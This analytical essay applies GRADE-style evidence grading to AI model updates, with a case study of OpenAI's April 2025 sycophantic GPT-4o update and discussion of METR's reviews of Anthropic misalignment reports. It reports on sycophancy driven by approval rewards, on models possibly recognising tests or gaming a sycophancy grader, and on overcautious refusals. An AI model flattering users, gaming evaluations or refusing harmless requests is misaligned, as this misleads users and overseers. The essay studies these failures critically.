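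The two arguments are compatible, because Navaie requires strong evidence for claims that a system is safe, while Casper and colleagues object to requiring it for claims that a system is dangerous. A developer can follow both by demanding strong evidence before a risky release and accepting weaker evidence for a rollback. Casper and colleagues' warning about missing evidence applies especially to companies, which decide what to measure in their own products. A team that never looked for harm to users in distress should not be able to cite the lack of evidence of such harm as support for its update.

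A low threshold can also lead a developer to overcorrect. If every alarming conversation produces a new restriction, the model will eventually refuse harmless requests and hedge its answers to simple questions. Each needless refusal does little damage, and few people will complain about one, so the developer may underestimate the total damage.

The number of alarms matters too. Suppose 2% of updates are seriously harmful, and an alarm goes off for 80% of harmful updates and 5% of sound ones. An update that sets it off has about a 25% chance of being seriously harmful, which is above the 5% threshold for a rollback in the example. Now suppose the developer adds 19 alarms for unrelated problems, each with the same 5% rate of false alarms. At least one of the 20 will go off for 64% of sound updates. If the developer knows only that some alarm went off, the chance that the update is seriously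 harmful is about 3%, too low to justify a rollback. The developer should choose in advance a few alarms that can trigger a rollback, and use the others to decide what to investigate.

Weak evidence of harm also justifies only some responses. It may justify temporarily returning to a version whose faults the developer already knows, but not retraining the model to be much more cautious, because the retrained model would be another new version with unknown faults. The developer should grade the evidence for the retrained model as it would for any other release.

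### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has rated conclusions and the evidence for them separately in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

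The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

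A GRADE panel rates all the relevant evidence, not just one company's document, so its rating would have included METR's tests. But METR was right to also record its objections to the report. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic might assume the same methods would be good enough for the next model, but an argument that depends on limited abilities becomes weaker whenever a more capable model appears. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

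A panel could apply the same distinction to a chatbot update that changes only how the model formats lists. If the team's only evidence that the update is harmless is a multiple-choice test, the panel might still agree that serious harm is unlikely, because only the formatting changed. It should then record that the test contributed almost nothing to that judgment, so that nobody relies on the same test for an update to the model's advice.

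### Safety cases and staged reviews

Developers are starting to organize their evidence into safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes these as comprehensive, structured arguments about risk that rest on evidence, like those in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal and concedes it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

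Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of the reports METR reviewed, has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. In one of the eight, Anthropic calls severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this. Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on earlier models and on its alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" based on its training methods and on experiments with deliberately harmful training.

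A safety case can therefore combine different kinds of evidence, which GRADE cannot do. But the pieces may share a flaw. If a model recognizes when it is being tested, both the experience with earlier models and the current alignment tests may be too reassuring. A developer could set out the argument in a safety case and grade the evidence behind each claim. Reviewers could then see which claim has the weakest support.

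Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims that outsiders can cleanly verify. Cotra also points out that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. Grading would help with the first problem by requiring companies to state an outcome and a threshold for every claim. It would not solve the second, but a panel could lower its rating to account for that uncertainty.

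OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also describes separate safeguards for research, use by the company's own staff and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These safeguards mostly address more serious dangers than an unpleasant tone, but a developer could use the same stages for behavioral changes.

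The main benefit of an intermediate stage is information. In the example with a 10% chance of harm, holding the version has an expected loss of 1.80 units. Releasing it to a random 1% of users would raise that to about 1.88, and the developer would learn how the version behaves in live conversations. But the added risk would fall on people who never agreed to it. If the suspected harm is serious, the developer should begin with staff or informed volunteers, even though the evidence will be less direct.

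### Can grading keep up with frequent updates?

OpenAI announced its four changes of tone in early 2026 about 18 days apart. That pace rules out long trials, but grading can be quick. Four raters who each spend two hours on each of four outcomes would work 32 hours in total and could finish in two days. Collecting the evidence takes longer, but the panel can grade the evidence that stays useful longest, such as a study of how people react to flattery, only once and add same-prompt results for each new version.

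The panel could also give some changes a shorter review. It should choose them by the outcomes they might affect rather than by the size of the edit, because two new sentences in a system prompt can affect how a model answers someone in distress, and a long rewrite of its formatting rules may not affect anyone's welfare.

Reviewing each update separately can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a panel sets its minimal important difference for the rate of sycophantic replies at 1 percentage point and ignores any smaller rise. Ten updates that each add 0.4 points would all pass, but together they would add 4 points. The developer should therefore also compare the current version with a fixed older one every few months.

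An urgent rollback cannot wait two days for a grade. The panel can agree in advance which alarms are serious enough to justify one, and let the staff on duty restore the old version when one of those alarms goes off. The panel can then grade the evidence while users are on the old version. If the team wants to bring the withdrawn version back, it should have to meet the stricter standard for a release, because the alarm is a new reason to doubt that version.

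## The April 2025 GPT-4o update, graded step by step

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company and its employees have since disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate how a GRADE panel would have rated the evidence available before the launch.

### What OpenAI knew when it launched

The update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, newer data, and memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said on May 2 that it believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

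Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. According to OpenAI, the offline evaluations generally looked good too, especially those of behavior.

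Accounts of the hands-on testing differ. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally and left it out of its test reports.

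OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results based on the testers' impressions alone. OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

The dates below come from OpenAI and from The Decoder (2025), a technology news site.

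| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the release |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Had returned free users to an earlier version, with paying users due to follow that day |

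By then users had posted many examples of the fault. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists replies that praised an absurd business idea and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Such posts are weak evidence, but a developer needs less evidence to roll back an update than to release one.

### The evidence profile

GRADE panels present their ratings in an evidence profile, a table with a row for each outcome. OpenAI published no effect sizes, sample sizes or confidence intervals for this update, so only the second column below comes from published accounts, and the last three columns are reconstructions.

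| Outcome and claim | Evidence before the launch (reported) | Starting level (reconstructed) | Reasons to rate down or up (reconstructed) | Final certainty (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term approval: users like the new version better | A/B test in which users preferred its replies and returned more often | High | Possibly down for imprecision; no reason to rate up | High at most |
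| Sycophancy: the new version is no more sycophantic than the old one | Good scores on tests of other behavior; no sycophancy test | High if both versions answered the same prompts, otherwise low | Down two levels for indirectness; no reason to rate up | Low or very low |
| Users' welfare: the new version leaves users no worse off | The same A/B test; no reported data on users' decisions, beliefs or health | High | Down two levels for indirectness, and a third for imprecision about users in distress; no reason to rate up | Low, and very low for users in distress |

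The rating for approval is the most generous possible. OpenAI ran the A/B test on a small number of users and picked HH as the best of several candidates. If five candidates were equally good, the highest scorer would on average score about 1.2 standard errors above its true value, so some of HH's lead may have been luck. OpenAI could check this from its own records. If the interval for the difference included zero, the rating would drop to moderate.

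Approval counts as a weak surrogate outcome in the welfare row. The row also has a separate rating for users in distress because a small test would have included few of them. OpenAI could not have filled that gap from its conversation logs either. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

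Their investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it probably played no part in most of these cases. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have happened anyway. But the cases show why a panel should have treated welfare as critical.

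The choice of comparison is another weakness. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, to keep its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which would include GG. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead dates the restored version to November 2024. If GG was the version in use before the launch, even a good sycophancy test would have compared HH with a version that was already too sycophantic, so the panel would have needed an older version as a second comparison.

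The testers' findings don't belong in the profile because GRADE-CERQual rates them separately. Their rating depends on whose account is right. "The tone feels off" is too vague to support more than very low confidence. If several testers independently noticed that HH validated users in over-the-top language, a panel could have moderate confidence that the behavior was real. The panel could also count how often each version did this.

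That count would not have taken long. Suppose each version had replied to 500 messages about users' plans, and the old one gave over-the-top validation in 10% of replies and the new one in 20%. The 95% interval for the increase would be about 6 to 14 percentage points. These rates are invented, but they show that a few hundred suitable prompts could have revealed a doubling.

### Three ways to read the same evidence

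A developer that ranks evidence only by method would put a randomized A/B test above the impressions of a few expert testers, and would launch the update. OpenAI did launch it, though it never said it was following such a ranking. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

The A/B test measured whether users liked the new version, and they apparently did. That result may well have been correct, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence that the new version was good for them.

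GRADE would have made that mistake harder, because the panel would have had to rate the evidence on welfare separately and would have found almost none. The overall rating would have been low or very low, since the critical outcome with the weakest evidence determines it. The panel could then have recommended a short delay to test for sycophancy.

But a GRADE rating alone would not have distinguished this update from OpenAI's other updates to GPT-4o. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, and nothing it has published suggests it measured users' welfare for the others. A panel would probably have rated the evidence on welfare low for all of them, including any that did no harm. A developer that held back every update with a low rating would rarely release anything.

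Knowing the mechanism would have given the panel a reason to worry about this update in particular. OpenAI had begun to reward the model for replies that users liked, and people often like agreement. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which preference models, which predict the replies people will choose, often favored convincing sycophantic answers over accurate ones. The study used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains. Training on approval should therefore push a model toward agreeing with users unless another reward counteracts it, and the update had weakened the reward that had been counteracting it.

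The mechanism also makes the good A/B result less reassuring. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to train the model, and its A/B tests use the same kind of rating to judge whether a new version is better. A model would do well on such a test whether it had learned to flatter or had become more helpful, so the result gives little evidence of which happened.

Still, this reasoning predicts only the direction of the fault. In its first statement on the update, OpenAI said it regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, so earlier versions may have learned from them without failing so obviously. Preference training did not always increase sycophancy in the small models that Yang and colleagues studied. A panel that blocked every update trained on user approval would have stopped some harmless ones.

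The explanation is also incomplete. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. According to Georgetown Law, an OpenAI model designer blamed the unintended effects of a system message. If GG was already sycophantic, the reward added in April can't explain the whole problem. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without each change in turn, and it has not reported doing so.

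The strongest case for delay combined the reward mechanism with the testers' findings. Engineers could have predicted from the rewards that the model would flatter users more, and testers noticed something like this in conversation. A panel only had to see that both were reasons to test for flattery, and that the evaluation lacked such a test.

### Would a panel have thought of sycophancy beforehand?

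Sycophancy is easy to include in the table in hindsight, so a fair test of the method is whether people who did not know the outcome would have included it.

OpenAI had good reasons to test for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behavior, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". A researcher had described the danger in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on a test had begun. In March, Altman had forwarded colleagues puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did.

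The Model Spec contains too many other rules for a panel to make each one a critical outcome, but a panel that asked what a reward for user approval might do would surely have put sycophancy near the top of its list. Harm to people prone to delusions would have been harder to foresee. OpenAI says it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

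In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica Hullman acknowledges that the effects of a change in tone are harder to predict than those of specific dangerous information. But Hullman finds it naive to have treated a model's personality as separate from safety when chatbots were already known to be able to persuade people of falsehoods.

Hullman also doubts that experts' impressions reliably indicate risk. Testers may disagree about what personality is appropriate, and their standards may shift as they learn what models can do. The April case can't show whether such impressions are reliable, because the public heard about the testers' unease only after the update had failed. If testers had felt the same about four earlier updates that turned out well, OpenAI would have had little reason to publish that.

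Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones.

| What the developer does | Faulty updates blocked, out of 10 | Sound updates blocked, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the testers | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks every update that makes testers uneasy | 8 | 27 |
| Runs a specific test when testers are uneasy, and blocks the update if it fails | About 7 | About 3 |

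The last row assumes that the specific test catches 90% of the faults and wrongly fails 10% of the sound updates. The developer would delay 35 updates for a few days for testing but would block only about ten. Letting unease trigger a test is therefore much better than letting it veto a launch, unless nobody can think of a test to run. A developer could replace the invented rates with real ones by recording its testers' impressions before every release.

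### What OpenAI promised to change

In its May 2 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (made-up information) as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

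The sycophancy tests would supply the direct evidence missing from the second row of the GRADE profile. Better A/B tests could do the same for the third row, but only if they measured something closer to users' welfare than approval is.

OpenAI also promised to let some volunteers try new versions early. Their complaints would be useful, but volunteers may like novelty more than other users do. The trial would compare the versions fairly only if OpenAI randomly assigned some volunteers to the old one.

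OpenAI's first statement also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, but some don't. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. Many of them objected that its successor was cold. Some may have had good reasons to prefer the older model, but satisfaction that lasts a year can still be a poor measure of welfare.

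Hullman's larger worry is that developers will keep patching one fault after another and have to search all of the model's behavior again whenever they add a new kind of feedback. Nobody can list every outcome in advance, but a panel can narrow the search by asking which behaviors a new reward would encourage, then watch for surprises after the release.

Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its promises. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. It also asked whether OpenAI had told affected users that the replies they received raised safety concerns.

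### What OpenAI has published since

The clearest evidence of progress comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In training GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

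This is much better evidence than OpenAI had in April. It concerns the right outcome, and random assignment protects the live comparison from confounding. The main concern is that OpenAI trained the model on a sycophancy score. If a similar automatic grader produced the results, the model may have learned to score well with responses that people would still find sycophantic. OpenAI also gave no confidence intervals. A panel could, for example, have moderate certainty that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but it would still have only indirect evidence about welfare. OpenAI called emotional dependency particularly hard to measure.

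The next change was harder to judge. Users complained that GPT-5 was too cold, so later in August OpenAI made it warmer, with phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy but gave no figures in its announcement. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* points out that OpenAI did not explain how praising users' messages differs from sycophancy. A test that counts only undeserved agreement would miss an increase in compliments. A panel would need to know what the test counted, and would want an interval narrow enough to rule out an important increase.

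Commercial pressure has continued to favor approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal rewards the same result that had made HH look good, so the people responsible for meeting it should not choose the outcomes for a grading panel, even though it is reasonable for a company to want more users.

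OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) later introduced a default model that makes better use of what users have shared, including in past chats. OpenAI had found that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, so a panel should ask for test results with memory switched on.

It should also ask for results by topic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which Willison quotes, reports sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

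OpenAI now publishes dated notes on changes to ChatGPT, as it promised. But in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the entries for new models between late September and the end of October contain no sycophancy results. The October 7 entry that introduced GPT-6 to ChatGPT describes the model's interactive features and who can use them, but lists no known faults in its behavior.

OpenAI's system cards give more detail about testing. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the alignment section to clarify which tests it had built after training the model, and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A panel grading a sycophancy result would also need to know which tests OpenAI had built after training.
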